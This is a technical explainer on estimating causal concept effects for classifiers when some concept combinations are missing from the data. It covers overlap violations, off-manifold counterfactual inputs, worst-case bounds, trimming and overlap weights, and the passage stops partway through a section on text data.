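# Missing concept combinations and off-manifold counterfactual inputs in concept explanations

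## What a concept effect is and what overlap requires

A classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an input such as a photo or an email and returns a score for each of several labels. A concept explanation describes how much a human-understandable property of the input, called a concept, changes those scores. Examples of concepts are eyeglasses in a portrait, politeness in an email and the quality of the food in a restaurant review. Someone auditing a hiring model, for instance, needs to know whether the applicant's gender changes the score, which a list of influential pixels or word fragments does not show.

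Correlation is an unreliable guide to which concepts affect a classifier's output. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, imagine a set of street photos in which the presence of cars and the presence of bicycles have a correlation of 0.8, and a classifier whose "bicycle" score does not depend on cars. Editing the cars out of the photos would barely change the score, but an explanation method that works from correlations may still name "car" as a reason for the label. Goyal and colleagues therefore proposed measuring how the score changes when the concept changes and everything else stays the same. This requires pairs of inputs that differ in a single concept, and usually only one input in each pair exists, so someone has to create the other.

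### From concepts to an input, and from the input to a score

The definition rests on a causal picture with two steps. First, concepts produce an input. Goyal and colleagues take the idea from earlier work on handwritten digits: a person intends to write a 7, the intention sets off a movement of the hand, and the movement leaves an image of a 7, so the concept comes before the pixels. For a street photo the causes include objects, background, lighting and camera angle. Whatever turns these into an input is the generator, $g$. Then the classifier $f$ maps the input to a score:

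$$(C_0,\dots,C_k) = h(\epsilon_C), \qquad X = g(C_0,\dots,C_k,\epsilon_X), \qquad \text{score} = f(X)$$

Here $h$ is the process that determines which concepts occur together, and the two $\epsilon$ terms represent chance. Anyone with access to $f$ can run it on any input, but how much is known about the generator varies. It may be anything from the natural process behind street photos, which nobody can write down, to a script that pastes one fixed picture of a car onto a background.

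An intervention, in the notation $do(C=1)$, overwrites the value of one concept before the generator runs. Suppose the world has supplied a face, a hair colour, a background and some light. The intervention $do(\text{eyeglasses}=1)$ puts glasses on that face whether or not the person would have worn them, leaves the rest alone and lets $g$ produce the photo. Conditioning is a different operation. It picks out the photos that already contain eyeglasses, and people who wear glasses may differ from people who don't in age, hair colour and much else. The causal concept effect (CaCE) compares two interventions:

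$$\text{CaCE}(C,f) = E_g[f(X)\mid do(C=1)] - E_g[f(X)\mid do(C=0)]$$

where $E_g$ is an average over the inputs that $g$ produces. If the CaCE of eyeglasses on the score for "woman" is 0.2, then putting glasses on everyone rather than on no one raises the average score by 0.2. For a concept with more than two values the same formula compares any two of them. The subscript $g$ is easy to overlook, but it makes the effect relative to a generator: two researchers who add cars to photos by different means may get different numbers for the same classifier, and both may be right.

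An average can also conceal effects that cancel, if glasses raise the score for some faces and lower it for others. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, defined the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) for a single input:

$$\text{ICaCE}_f(x_u, c') = E_g[f(X)\mid do(C=c'),\, U=u] - f(x_u)$$

The symbol $u$ stands for the state of the world behind the input $x_u$. Abraham and colleagues work with restaurant reviews, so $u$ is one diner's evening. In their toy example, a reviewer praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter. The counterfactual input is the review the same diner would have written if the lobster had been terrible but the decor and the waiter unchanged. The formula still takes an expectation because the same evening could lead to more than one review. In practice, they subtract the score of the original review from the score of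 one human-edited version, and average these differences over many pairs to estimate the CaCE.

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* that a true counterfactual requires the complete data-generating process, meaning the exact mathematical rules by which concepts and chance produce a text. A diagram of which concept influences which is not enough. Nobody has those rules for restaurant reviews, so every practical method only approximates the counterfactual. A person can edit the text, a language model can rewrite it, or the researcher can search the existing data for a real input that has the new concept value and agrees with the original on the other concepts. This last method, called matching, fails if the data contain no such input.

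### Overlap

Suppose a researcher has ordinary data and no means of editing anything. She can still recover the CaCE if two conditions hold. Ignorability, which epidemiologists call exchangeability, holds if, among inputs that agree on the other relevant concepts, those with the concept and those without it would receive the same scores on average under the same intervention. Overlap, also known as positivity, is a condition on which combinations occur. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, state it for medical treatments; with a concept $C$ in the place of the treatment and $Z$ for the other relevant concepts, it reads

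$$\Pr(C=c \mid Z=z) \ge \epsilon > 0 \quad \text{for every value } c \text{ and every } z \text{ with } \Pr(Z=z)>0$$

Overlap requires that wherever a setting of the other relevant concepts occurs, every value of the concept under study, $C$, also occurs with at least some minimum probability $\epsilon$. The relevant concepts are chiefly confounders, which correlate with $C$ and also affect the score. Gat and colleagues leave out mediators, the concepts through which $C$ affects the score, unless the question is about the direct effect alone. Each added concept makes overlap harder to satisfy because it multiplies the number of joint settings, which already reaches 1,048,576 with twenty yes-or-no concepts.

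When both conditions hold, the researcher can replace the intervention with quantities that she can compute from data:

$$E[f(X)\mid do(C=c)] = \sum_z E[f(X)\mid C=c, Z=z]\,\Pr(Z=z)$$

She averages the score within each setting of the other concepts and weights each average by how common that setting is. An invented set of 1,000 portraits shows where this method fails. Each cell gives the number of photos and their mean score for the label "woman".

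| | Eyeglasses | No eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|
| Not blonde | 200 photos, mean 0.50 | 500 photos, mean 0.40 |
| Blonde | no photos | 300 photos, mean 0.80 |

Averaged over hair colour, photos with eyeglasses score 0.50 and photos without score 0.55, so glasses appear to lower the score. Among people who are not blonde, however, the score is 0.10 higher with glasses. The formula should resolve this conflict by weighting the non-blonde and blonde rows at 0.7 and 0.3. Without eyeglasses it gives 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.52. With eyeglasses it gives 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × $m$, where $m$ is the mean score of blonde people in glasses, which is unknown because the data contains no such photos. The CaCE is therefore 0.3$m$ − 0.17, which is positive if $m$ exceeds about 0.57 and negative if $m$ is smaller. The table is not enough to determine which sign is correct.

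A nearly empty cell causes a milder form of the same problem. If the set included two photos of blonde people in glasses, those two would have to represent all 302 blonde people in it. A common estimator, which weights each score by the inverse of the probability of its concept value, would multiply each of those two scores by 151. Zivich and colleagues warn that probabilities close to zero make such estimates unstable.

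### Why a cell is empty

A missing combination may be contradictory by definition, like a completely bald head with blonde hair. It may be coherent but not occur in the world, like a wild polar bear in a rainforest. Or it may occur in the world and be missing only from the dataset, as is presumably true of blonde people in eyeglasses.

Goyal and colleagues assume that one can set a single concept and leave all the others unchanged, and they note that this might fail if some concepts are mutually exclusive. For example, giving a bald head blonde hair removes the baldness. No input could show both, so this intervention has no effect to estimate for that head, even with more data or a better generator.

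Epidemiologists usually distinguish only two classes of overlap violation. Zivich and colleagues call them deterministic violations (structural violations, in the terminology used here) and stochastic violations (chance violations). A structural violation is a problem of identifiability, because no quantity of data from that population would determine the effect without further assumptions. Their example is the effect of pregnancy on cardiovascular disease among all residents of the United States, many of whom could not become pregnant. A chance violation is a problem of estimability, because the population contains the combination but the sample happens to lack it. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* classes both biological and logical impossibility as deterministic, which makes sense in medicine, where neither kind of patient will ever appear. For concept explanations it is useful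 to separate the two, because an illustrator can paint the polar bear in the rainforest and a classifier can score the painting.

Freiesleben (2020) makes a similar division, but of inputs, in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. His example is a classifier that approves or rejects loans based on an applicant's salary and number of pets.

| Why the combination is missing | Freiesleben's term and example | Epidemiologists' term | Would more data fill the cell? |
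|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | Meaningless: a negative number of pets | Structural | No |
| Does not occur in the world | Unrealistic: five million pets | Structural | No |
| Missing from this dataset | Unseen but realistic: €29,000 and four pets | Chance | Yes, eventually |

The fit is close because the concepts, salary and pets, make up the whole input. It is looser for images, since an array of random pixels is meaningless without being a contradictory combination of concepts.

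The border between structural and chance violations is also less clear than the table suggests. Doctors should never give penicillin to a patient with a known allergy to it, but some do by mistake, so the probability is not quite zero. Zivich and colleagues still count this as a structural violation. Oakes, Messer and Mason (2010), in *Messer et al. Respond to "Positivity in Practice"*, go further, arguing that social forces can be as deterministic as anatomy or a two-headed coin. Wealthy people rarely live in poor neighbourhoods, and those who choose to are unlike most wealthy people, so they are bad substitutes for the missing comparison group. The same worry applies outside epidemiology, the field they were writing about. If the only blonde person with eyeglasses in a photo collection is wearing a fancy-dress costume, the cell is not empty, but its one photo is a poor guide to other blonde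 people in glasses.

Researchers cannot tell from the data alone why a group contains no untreated people. Zivich and colleagues give a table of 246 people in which one group of fifteen has no untreated members. The table could come from a population in which going without treatment is impossible for that group, or from one in which it has a probability of 0.01. In the second population, a group of fifteen would have no untreated members about 86 per cent of the time (0.99^15), so this is the likely outcome, although Zivich and colleagues describe it as bad luck. The group would need about 300 people to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one untreated person. Researchers need background knowledge to tell the two populations apart. This matters because collecting more data fixes only chance violations. When the violation is structural, researchers have to narrow the population,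 settle for bounds on the effect or bring in outside assumptions.

### The data manifold

Overlap is a condition on concepts, but a classifier receives pixels or words. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the standard format for handwritten digits, consists of 784 numbers. With 256 shades for each pixel, there are $256^{784}$ possible images, and practically all of them look like static. Only a tiny fraction arise naturally from the data-generating mechanism. Freiesleben calls this subset the data manifold, and the training data are a sample from it. An off-manifold input lies where the training distribution has little or no probability.

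An edited input can leave the manifold even when its concept combination is common, so a dataset with no empty cells can still give rise to off-manifold inputs. For example, portraits of dark-haired women without glasses may fill half the dataset, but removing the glasses from a portrait of a dark-haired woman may leave a smear across the bridge of her nose and a shadow from the missing frames, which no camera produces. Freiesleben describes how small changes can break dependencies that hold in the real world. In the loan example, moving an applicant with an income of €10,000 from no pets to 22 is a small step by some measures of distance, but it breaks the dependency between income and how many pets a person can afford. Neighbouring pixels depend on each other far more strongly than pets and income do. Freiesleben is discussing inputs found by a search algorithm rather than retouched photos,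 but an editing artefact breaks the same sort of dependency. Abraham and colleagues similarly warn that methods that alter inputs or a network's internal states tend to yield implausible results unless researchers control the alteration carefully.

A missing combination makes the problem harder to avoid, because skilful editing no longer helps. If no training photo shows blonde hair together with eyeglasses, then any photo that does falls outside the region the training photos cover, even if nobody retouched it. However, the dataset that lacks the combination may not be the one the developers used for training. An auditor's 1,000 portraits can easily lack a combination that is plentiful in a training set of millions. If the combination is missing from the training data by chance, the new photo is still on the manifold of the wider population, but this helps little in practice because the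 classifier was trained on nothing like it.

### Extrapolation by the generator and by the classifier

In medicine, an empty cell means a missing outcome, because if nobody in a group went untreated, nobody knows how its members would have fared without treatment. In concept explanations, the classifier returns a score for anything in the right format, so the outcome is always available but the input is missing. The generator may have to extrapolate when it makes that input, and the classifier may have to extrapolate when it scores it. A model extrapolates when it produces an output in a region where it had no training data.

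Either problem can occur without the other. Goyal and colleagues generate images with a conditional variational autoencoder, a neural network that they train on photos to produce new images with requested concept values. They caution that this network is also open to confounding and may add cars when bicycles are requested. The result is then an ordinary street scene that the classifier's training data covered well. Its score is as dependable as any, but the comparison mixes the effect of a bicycle with the effect of a car. Now suppose a photographer takes two photos of a blonde volunteer from the same spot, one with glasses and one without. The pair is very close to a true counterfactual, but if the training data contained no blonde people in glasses, the classifier still extrapolates on the photo with glasses.

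A line of algebra separates the two. Let $x$ be the original input, $x'$ its true counterfactual and $\hat{x}'$ the version that the generator supplies. Then

$$f(\hat{x}') - f(x) = \big[f(x') - f(x)\big] + \big[f(\hat{x}') - f(x')\big]$$

The left side is the estimate. The first bracket is the individual effect, and the second is the error due to the generator. Extrapolation by the classifier adds no third bracket, because the effect is defined as a difference between scores of $f$, which makes $f(x')$ the correct number to use even if $f$ had no training data near $x'$. Without such data, though, it is doubtful whether that score is informative about the concept, since another network could agree with $f$ on every training input and still give $x'$ a quite different score. Checking an estimate against true counterfactuals can expose a bad generator but not an extrapolating classifier, because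 $f(x')$ is also part of the true effect.

The failures are separate, but they can make each other worse. Freiesleben observes that in regions without training data, a model may label an input differently from its neighbours. A blemish too slight to matter on a familiar kind of portrait may then change the score a lot in these regions, and the generator's error becomes largest where the effect is hardest to interpret.

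## What can be identified when a concept combination is missing

A researcher has identified an effect when her assumptions and unlimited data of the kind she has would leave only one possible value for it. If a concept combination is missing, the assumptions and data usually leave a range of values.

### The adjustment formula

Take an invented collection of photos of people and a classifier that scores each photo for the label "tourist". The concept $C$ is 1 if the person wears a hat. The only other relevant concept, $Z$, is 1 for outdoor photos and 0 for indoor photos. The average score under an intervention is a weighted average over the two settings:

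$$E[f(X)\mid do(C=c)] = \sum_z E[f(X)\mid do(C=c), Z=z]\,\Pr(Z=z\mid do(C=c))$$

So far this is only arithmetic, and two assumptions turn it into something the researcher can compute. Putting a hat on someone does not move them indoors, so $\Pr(Z=z\mid do(C=c))$ equals $\Pr(Z=z)$. Ignorability lets her replace $do(C=c)$ inside the expectation with $C=c$. Subtracting the result for no hat from the result for a hat gives

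$$\text{CaCE} = \sum_z \big\{E[f(X)\mid C=1, Z=z] - E[f(X)\mid C=0, Z=z]\big\}\Pr(Z=z)$$

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, write the average effect of a medical treatment in the same form. If no indoor photo shows a hat, one of the four averages has no value:

$$E[f(X)\mid C=1,Z=0] = \frac{E\big[f(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{C=1,Z=0\}\big]}{\Pr(C=1,Z=0)} = \frac{0}{0}$$

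The researcher can't drop this term, because its weight is the share of indoor photos, which is not zero.

Goyal and colleagues doubt that anyone can use this formula with confidence on natural images, even when every cell has data. A list of concepts will rarely include everything that confounds the relation between a concept and an image, and conditioning on the pixels can't make up for the missing confounders because the concepts cause the pixels. Their objection is to assuming ignorability, which the calculations below do to isolate the effect of the empty cell.

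### Worst-case bounds

Suppose half the photos were taken outdoors and the collection is large enough that sampling error is negligible. The mean scores are as follows.

| | Hat | No hat |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors ($Z=1$) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Indoors ($Z=0$) | no photos, mean $u$ unknown | 0.2 |

If everyone wore a hat, the average score would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × $u$ = 0.45 + 0.5$u$. If no one did, it would be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. The CaCE is therefore 0.05 + 0.5$u$. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so $u$ does too, and the CaCE lies in [0.05, 0.55]. The interval's width, 0.5, is the share of indoor photos times the range of the score, and more photos from the same source would not reduce it. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, credit Manski (1990) with showing that a bounded outcome allows sharp bounds of this kind, the narrowest that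 the data and assumptions permit.

Among outdoor photos, where overlap holds, the effect is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. This happens to be the midpoint of the interval, but the data give no reason to prefer it to the other values in the interval. If half the outdoor photos show a hat, then photos with hats average 0.9. Two thirds of the photos without hats are indoor ones, so photos without hats average (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.75, or about 0.33. The raw difference between all photos with hats and all photos without them is therefore about 0.57, which is larger than any value the CaCE can take.

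In this example the researcher at least knows that hats raise the average score. If the mean for indoor photos without hats were 0.4 instead of 0.2, she couldn't tell whether hats raise or lower it, because the average with no hats would be 0.50 and the CaCE would be −0.05 + 0.5$u$, which lies in [−0.05, 0.45].

Even when a combination is missing, the effect of a concept can still be identified exactly for the examples that have it. D'Amour and colleagues point out that the effect among treated people requires overlap on one side only, meaning that everyone like them must have had some chance of going untreated. All the hats in the example are outdoors, where bare heads are common, so the effect of hats among the people who wear them is exactly 0.3. Among people without hats, the effect could be anything from −0.03 to 0.63. The existing photos are therefore enough to measure what the hats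 in the collection contribute to its scores, but finding out what adding hats would do requires indoor photos of people in hats.

### Assumptions that narrow the bounds

A regression model will give a value for the empty cell even though the cell has no data. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024), a review of four decades of work on job-training data, describes how models with an assumed functional form bypass the need for overlap by extrapolating effects to groups that differ substantially. An additive model, in which a hat adds the same amount to the score everywhere, sets $u$ to 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 and the CaCE to 0.30. A logistic model without an interaction between hats and location assumes that a hat multiplies the odds by the same factor everywhere. Outdoors the odds rise from 1.5 to 9, a factor of six. Multiplying the indoor odds of 0.25 by six gives 1.5, which corresponds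 to a score of 0.6 and a CaCE of 0.35. Both models fit the three known cells perfectly, so no goodness-of-fit test on these means can distinguish between them.

A more cautious researcher might assume only that the indoor effect is within some distance $\delta$ of the outdoor effect. The CaCE then lies within $\delta/2$ of 0.3, so a $\delta$ of 0.2 gives [0.2, 0.4]. She can also ask how different the indoor effect would have to be to change her conclusion. In the version with the uncertain sign, hats would lower the average score only if the indoor effect were below −0.3, a complete reversal of the outdoor effect. Some readers will find this implausible enough to accept that the effect is positive, but that conclusion rests on their judgment about the classifier rather than on the data alone.

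For a concept on a continuous scale, such as brightness, the corresponding assumption is smoothness, meaning that the mean score changes by at most $L$ for each unit of brightness. Suppose hats occur only in bright photos, the mean score at the dimmest level with hats is 0.7, and $L$ is 0.1. At three units darker, the mean with hats must lie between 0.4 and 1. The bounds widen with distance from the data until they are no tighter than the worst-case bounds. $L$ is hard to justify because a researcher can observe how steeply the score changes only where she has photos, and a neural network's score may change more steeply elsewhere.

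Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, address the milder case where data are scarce but not absent. They separate the average effect into two estimands (quantities to be estimated) and report uncertainty that scales with overlap. In their illustration, treatment becomes almost certain or almost impossible towards the ends of a covariate's range. There, a standard estimator that combines a regression with inverse-probability weights gives wide confidence intervals that fluctuate around the true effect.

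### What access to the classifier adds

Since a classifier can score any input, its owner could compute $u$ if she had indoor photos of people in hats. What she lacks is the distribution of such photos. Writing $q$ for the distribution of indoor hat photos that the generator would produce,

$$u = \int f(x)\,q(x)\,dx$$

The researcher knows $f$ completely but has no observations from $q$. Straw sun hats might give a mean score of 0.8 and a CaCE of 0.45, while chefs' hats might give a mean of 0.3 and a CaCE of 0.20. Trying several kinds of hat shows how sensitive the CaCE is to the choice, but it doesn't produce a bound, because an untried kind could fall outside the range. The interval shrinks to a point only when the researcher assumes a particular $q$. Using a single image generator amounts to assuming one, even if nobody states it.

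Whether data can test the assumption depends on why the cell is empty. With a chance violation, people do wear hats indoors somewhere in the wider population, so more photos could show that the assumed mix of hats was wrong. With a structural violation, there may be no real mix to discover. For example, nobody can check whether an illustrator's paintings of polar bears in rainforests are a representative sample, so choosing $q$ becomes part of defining the question.

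In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) report a result that leaves out this uncertainty. They explain a classifier that labels portraits from CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 celebrity photos, as young or old. They make counterfactual inputs with StarGAN, a neural network that alters a photo to match requested attributes. For people without grey hair whom the classifier labels young, they estimate a probability of 0.318 that grey hair would change the label to old. They acknowledge that the generated images with grey hair are comparatively poor, presumably because the dataset is imbalanced, and that the poor quality may have helped change the label in one of their examples.

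Some results are given as intervals. For example, making a young person old would change the label with a probability between 0.970 and 0.973. This interval covers uncertainty about the exact rules by which age influences grey hair and glasses, but not errors in the altered photos, so it would be just as narrow if StarGAN drew grey hair badly.

### Finding the empty cells

With a handful of concepts, a table of counts is enough to find missing combinations, and it also shows how quickly data run out. Bjøru and colleagues started with 2,000 test photos, of which 1,505 met the conditions for the grey-hair question. Of these, 43 showed men with glasses and 15 showed women with glasses, so their estimate of 0.400 for the women corresponds to six photos. These are counts of the photos they edited, and a thorough check would also count real photos with the combinations that the editing produces.

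When there are too many concepts to tabulate, researchers usually model the propensity score, $e(z) = \Pr(C=1\mid Z=z)$, which is the probability that an input has the concept given its other concepts. Scores close to 0 or 1 mark regions where inputs with or without the concept are missing or rare. However, the estimated scores depend on the model. A logistic regression without interactions may give blonde men a 5 per cent chance of wearing glasses even if the dataset contains no blonde men with glasses. A very flexible model can err in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues note that propensity scores move towards 0 and 1 as a model becomes more complex, and reach them exactly if the model finds a plane that separates the two groups in the sample. They recommend sorting the data into tenths by predicted propensity and comparing the predicted and observed rates in each.

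*Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) describes a geometric test by King and Zeng (2006) that can be used for continuous concepts. It checks whether every treated unit lies inside the convex hull of the untreated units and vice versa. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the points. If the data pass, filling in a missing outcome counts as interpolation rather than extrapolation, but data with a moderate number of covariates rarely pass. Even when they do, there may be no examples near the point being filled in. For instance, a photo of a 45-year-old lies inside the hull of a collection in which everyone is 20 or 70.

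A propensity score can flag 200 photos without telling anyone what they have in common. Decision trees give a description in terms of the concepts themselves, such as "indoor photos of men". Ter-Minassian, Szlak and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation*, discuss PositiviTree, which fits an ordinary decision tree to predict who receives the treatment, and introduce their own method, BICauseTree. It works as follows:

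1. For each covariate, compute the difference in means between treated and untreated people, scaled by its spread, and pick the covariate with the largest difference.
2. Split the data at the value of that covariate most strongly associated with treatment, according to a statistical test.
3. Repeat within each part until the groups are balanced or too small, or the tree reaches its maximum depth.
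4. Prune splits that are not significant after a correction for multiple testing, unless a split further down is.
5. Flag the final groups that lack overlap and estimate no effect for them.

For a concept explanation, the flagged groups list the combinations that someone would have to generate inputs for. The list may be incomplete because the tree considers one covariate at a time and can stop when no single covariate is out of balance. It can therefore miss an empty combination whose concepts each look balanced on their own.

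### Changing the population or the intervention

The usual response to an empty cell is to discard it, a practice known as trimming. *Moving the Goalposts* (Crump, Hotz and colleagues, 2006) makes this systematic by finding the part of the population that allows the most precise estimate. If outcomes are equally variable everywhere, the variance of the estimate for a group in which a share $e$ is treated is proportional to $1/[e(1-e)]$ divided by the group's size, so including a group in which almost everyone or almost no one is treated makes the overall estimate less precise. In their simplest example, the only covariate is sex. With equal numbers of men and women and half the men treated, their formula implies that dropping the women improves precision once fewer than about 9 per cent of them are treated, even though it halves the sample. For a wide range of distributions, they find that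 dropping everyone with a propensity score outside [0.1, 0.9] is a good approximation to the best rule.

In the hat example, trimming removes the indoor photos and leaves an effect of 0.3. Trimming can remove far more than that. In the job-training data that economists have been reanalysing since 1986, the optimal rule of Crump and colleagues discards 2,363 of 2,675 people. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* still concludes that when overlap is this poor, trimming often matters more than the choice of estimator.

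Trimming changes the population that the estimate describes. Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018) warn that the new population may not represent the one policymakers care about. Crump and colleagues accept that they may be sacrificing external validity, and say that they did not choose their subpopulation out of any intrinsic interest in it. They describe one use for which the change matters less, which is finding out whether a drug harms at least some group of patients. An auditor who wants to know whether an applicant's gender ever changes a hiring score is in a similar position. A clear effect among the applicants who remain after trimming would show that it does, but finding no effect there would not rule it out, because the model may respond to gender only in the unusual applications that she discarded.

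Li and colleagues report that results can also be sensitive to where a sharp cutoff falls. With a cutoff of 0.1, an input with an estimated propensity of 0.099 is excluded while one with 0.101 is fully included, so small errors in the propensity model change the population under study. *Asymptotic causal inference with observational studies trimmed by the estimated propensity scores* (2017) notes that, because of this abrupt change, estimates of the trimmed effect do not converge at the usual rate, in which the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

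Li and colleagues propose overlap weights as a gradual alternative. Each input with the concept gets the weight $1-e$ and each input without it gets $e$, so an input counts for more if it could easily have had the other value. Each group of inputs with the same covariates then counts in proportion to its size times $e(1-e)$. The factor $e(1-e)$ peaks at $e=0.5$ and falls to zero when a cell is empty. If outcomes are equally variable with and without the concept, no other weighting that balances the covariates gives an estimate with smaller variance in large samples.

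The weights used to average the indoor and outdoor effects determine which population the average describes. This becomes visible when a few indoor photos show a hat, rather than none. If 2 per cent of indoor photos show one and those photos have a mean score of 0.3, the effect of a hat is 0.1 indoors, compared with 0.3 outdoors.

| Population | Weight of a group, besides its size | Effect of a hat |
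|---|---|---|
| All photos (the CaCE) | 1 | 0.20 |
| Photos with a hat | $e$ | 0.29 |
| Photos without a hat | $1-e$ | 0.17 |
| Overlap population | $e(1-e)$ | 0.29 |
| Trimmed to [0.1, 0.9] | 1 or 0 | 0.30 |

All five numbers are correct. Inverse-probability weighting would give each indoor hat photo a weight of 50 when estimating the CaCE, whereas overlap weights never exceed 1.

Crump and colleagues had derived the same $e(1-e)$ weighting but treated using the resulting population as an admission that the original question was too hard. Li and colleagues argue that this population is interesting in its own right because its patients currently receive each treatment in substantial proportions. They also argue that nobody would switch every patient to one treatment. The argument is weaker for classifiers, because scoring a photo with a hat harms no one and a person auditing a classifier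 often cares most about unusual inputs, which overlap weights play down.

Another option is to keep every photo and change the intervention. Instead of putting a hat on everyone, the researcher makes hats more likely wherever they already occur, for example by multiplying their odds by a factor $k$. The new probability is

$$e_k(z) = \frac{k\,e(z)}{k\,e(z) + 1 - e(z)}$$

If $e(z)$ is 0, then $e_k(z)$ is also 0, so the intervention never requires a photo of a kind that does not exist. With $k=2$, the share of hats outdoors rises from a half to two thirds and the indoor share stays at zero. The mean score outdoors rises from 0.75 to 0.80 and the overall mean from 0.475 to 0.500. The effect is therefore 0.025, and calculating it does not require $u$. Mistakes about rare combinations also change the result little. If 1 per cent of people indoors wear hats but the sample missed them, including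 them would change the result by at most 0.004.

This robustness comes from requiring very little information about the missing combination. The figure of 0.025 measures how the average score would change with the mix of photos, so it depends on how common hats are in the collection as well as on the classifier. The same classifier would get a different figure on another collection even if all its mean scores were the same. The figure also doesn't show how the classifier would score a photo of a hat indoors.

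### Overlap with many concepts

All these methods work best when few concepts need adjusting for. However, the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that adjusting for more covariates usually makes ignorability, and so a fair comparison, more plausible, but also makes the treatment easier to predict, which reduces overlap. A researcher who adjusted for the entire wording of an email would have no overlap, because the wording determines whether the email is polite.

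D'Amour and colleagues quantify this tension by studying strict overlap, the requirement that the propensity score stay between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$ for some fixed $\eta$ above zero. The guarantees of many modern estimators depend on it. If strict overlap holds, no method can predict the concept from the other concepts with an accuracy above $1-\eta$, which gives a quick check. For example, if a simple model predicts from the other concepts whether a person wears a hat and is right 97 per cent of the time on a large set of new photos, strict overlap fails for any $\eta$ above about 0.03.

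Their main theorem limits how much photos with and without the concept can differ on everything else. If half the photos show a hat, then strict overlap implies

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\big|\mu_1^{(k)}-\mu_0^{(k)}\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{\lVert\Sigma\rVert}{p}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)}-4}$$

The left side is the average difference between the two groups' means across $p$ other concepts, and $\lVert\Sigma\rVert$ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of those concepts in either group, which grows as they become more correlated. If $\eta=0.1$ and the concepts are yes-or-no and independent of one another within each group, the right side is at most $1.33/\sqrt{p}$. With 100 concepts, their frequencies can then differ between the groups by at most 13 percentage points on average, and with 10,000 by at most 1.3 points. The limit tightens because many small differences can together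 make the hat almost perfectly predictable, even when each would be harmless alone.

If the concepts are correlated because a few underlying factors account for most of their variation, $\lVert\Sigma\rVert$ grows with $p$ and the bound need not tighten. This probably applies to portraits, where beards, make-up and earrings all vary with gender. Overlap is also easier to satisfy if only a few concepts influence whether the concept under study is present, since overlap in those few is then enough. D'Amour and colleagues caution that this assumption restricts the confounders in ways that may not be plausible.

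Trimming leaves little data when the other concepts predict hats accurately. D'Amour and colleagues prove that the share of the population with propensity scores between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$ is at most the error rate of the best possible predictor of treatment, divided by $\eta$. If the other concepts predict hats with 98 per cent accuracy, trimming to [0.1, 0.9] keeps at most a fifth of the photos. At 99 per cent, it keeps at most a tenth. D'Amour and colleagues suggest looking for ways to remove information from the covariates instead of removing people, for example by leaving out variables that predict the treatment but don't affect the outcome themselves. For a classifier, that means leaving out concepts that predict hats but don't affect the score, and identifying them requires the same kind of effect estimate.

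### Mutually exclusive concepts

The bounds above assume that $u$ has a true value that is unknown. This assumption fails if we relabel the table so that $Z=1$ means a head with hair, $Z=0$ a completely bald head and $C=1$ blonde hair. Then $u$ would be the average score of bald heads with blonde hair, and Goyal and colleagues concede that the intervention may fail for contradictory combinations of this kind. Even if the three known means stayed the same and the formula for the CaCE were still 0.05 + 0.5$u$, it would be a mistake to report the interval [0.05, 0.55], because the interval presupposes a true value inside it.

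Whether two concepts exclude each other depends on how they are defined. If "blonde hair" includes wigs, a bald man can have it, a photographer can take the picture, and $u$ is an ordinary unknown again. If it doesn't, the researcher has to change the question. She could restrict it to people with hair, which gives an effect of 0.3 and loses nothing here, since the excluded photos had no effect to estimate. She could also intervene on two concepts at once and give bald people blonde hair. If ignorability holds for both concepts together, the average score becomes 0.9 for everyone and the effect is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. That is the average of 0.3 for people who already had hair and 0.7 for people who were bald, and the 0.7 combines the effect of having hair with the effect of its colour. A third option is a backtracking counterfactual, in which she asks what earlier circumstances would have led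 to blonde hair, without intervening on the concepts.

Recoding the concepts is often simpler, because the CaCE can compare any two values of a concept that has several. If "bald", "dark" and "blonde" are three values of a single concept, every photo has exactly one of them and the contradiction disappears. The researcher then has to specify which alternative she is comparing against. If everyone in the table with hair that isn't blonde has dark hair, the effect of blonde rather than dark hair is 0.3, and the effect of blonde hair rather than baldness is 0.7. Goyal and colleagues also define an average effect over all alternatives to a base value, but their printed formula divides by the number of values, $N$, although there are only $N-1$ alternatives. Taken literally, it would give a nonzero effect for a concept that the classifier ignores.

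## Concepts that the input fully determines

Overlap can fail even when every combination of concepts is plentiful, if an analyst adjusts for the whole input instead of a list of concepts. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, use the example of whether polite emails get faster replies than rude ones. Emails also differ in topic and writing level, which may affect both their tone and the response time. Nobody has a complete list of such confounders, but most of them should be visible in the text, so an analyst might use a language model to adjust for all of it.

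Unfortunately, the text also contains the tone. If $C=1$ means that an email is polite and $X$ is its full text, then

$$\Pr(C=1\mid X=x)\in\{0,1\}\quad\text{for every email } x$$

To compare like with like, the analyst would need a polite email and a rude email made up of the same words.

### Splitting the text

Gui and Veitch's solution is to adjust for less than the whole text. In their causal model, a writer chooses a tone $C$ and other properties $Z$, such as the topic, and these produce the text. A reader then perceives a tone $\tilde C$ and responds. They divide the text into three parts:

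- $X_C$ depends only on the tone, like "please" and "many thanks".
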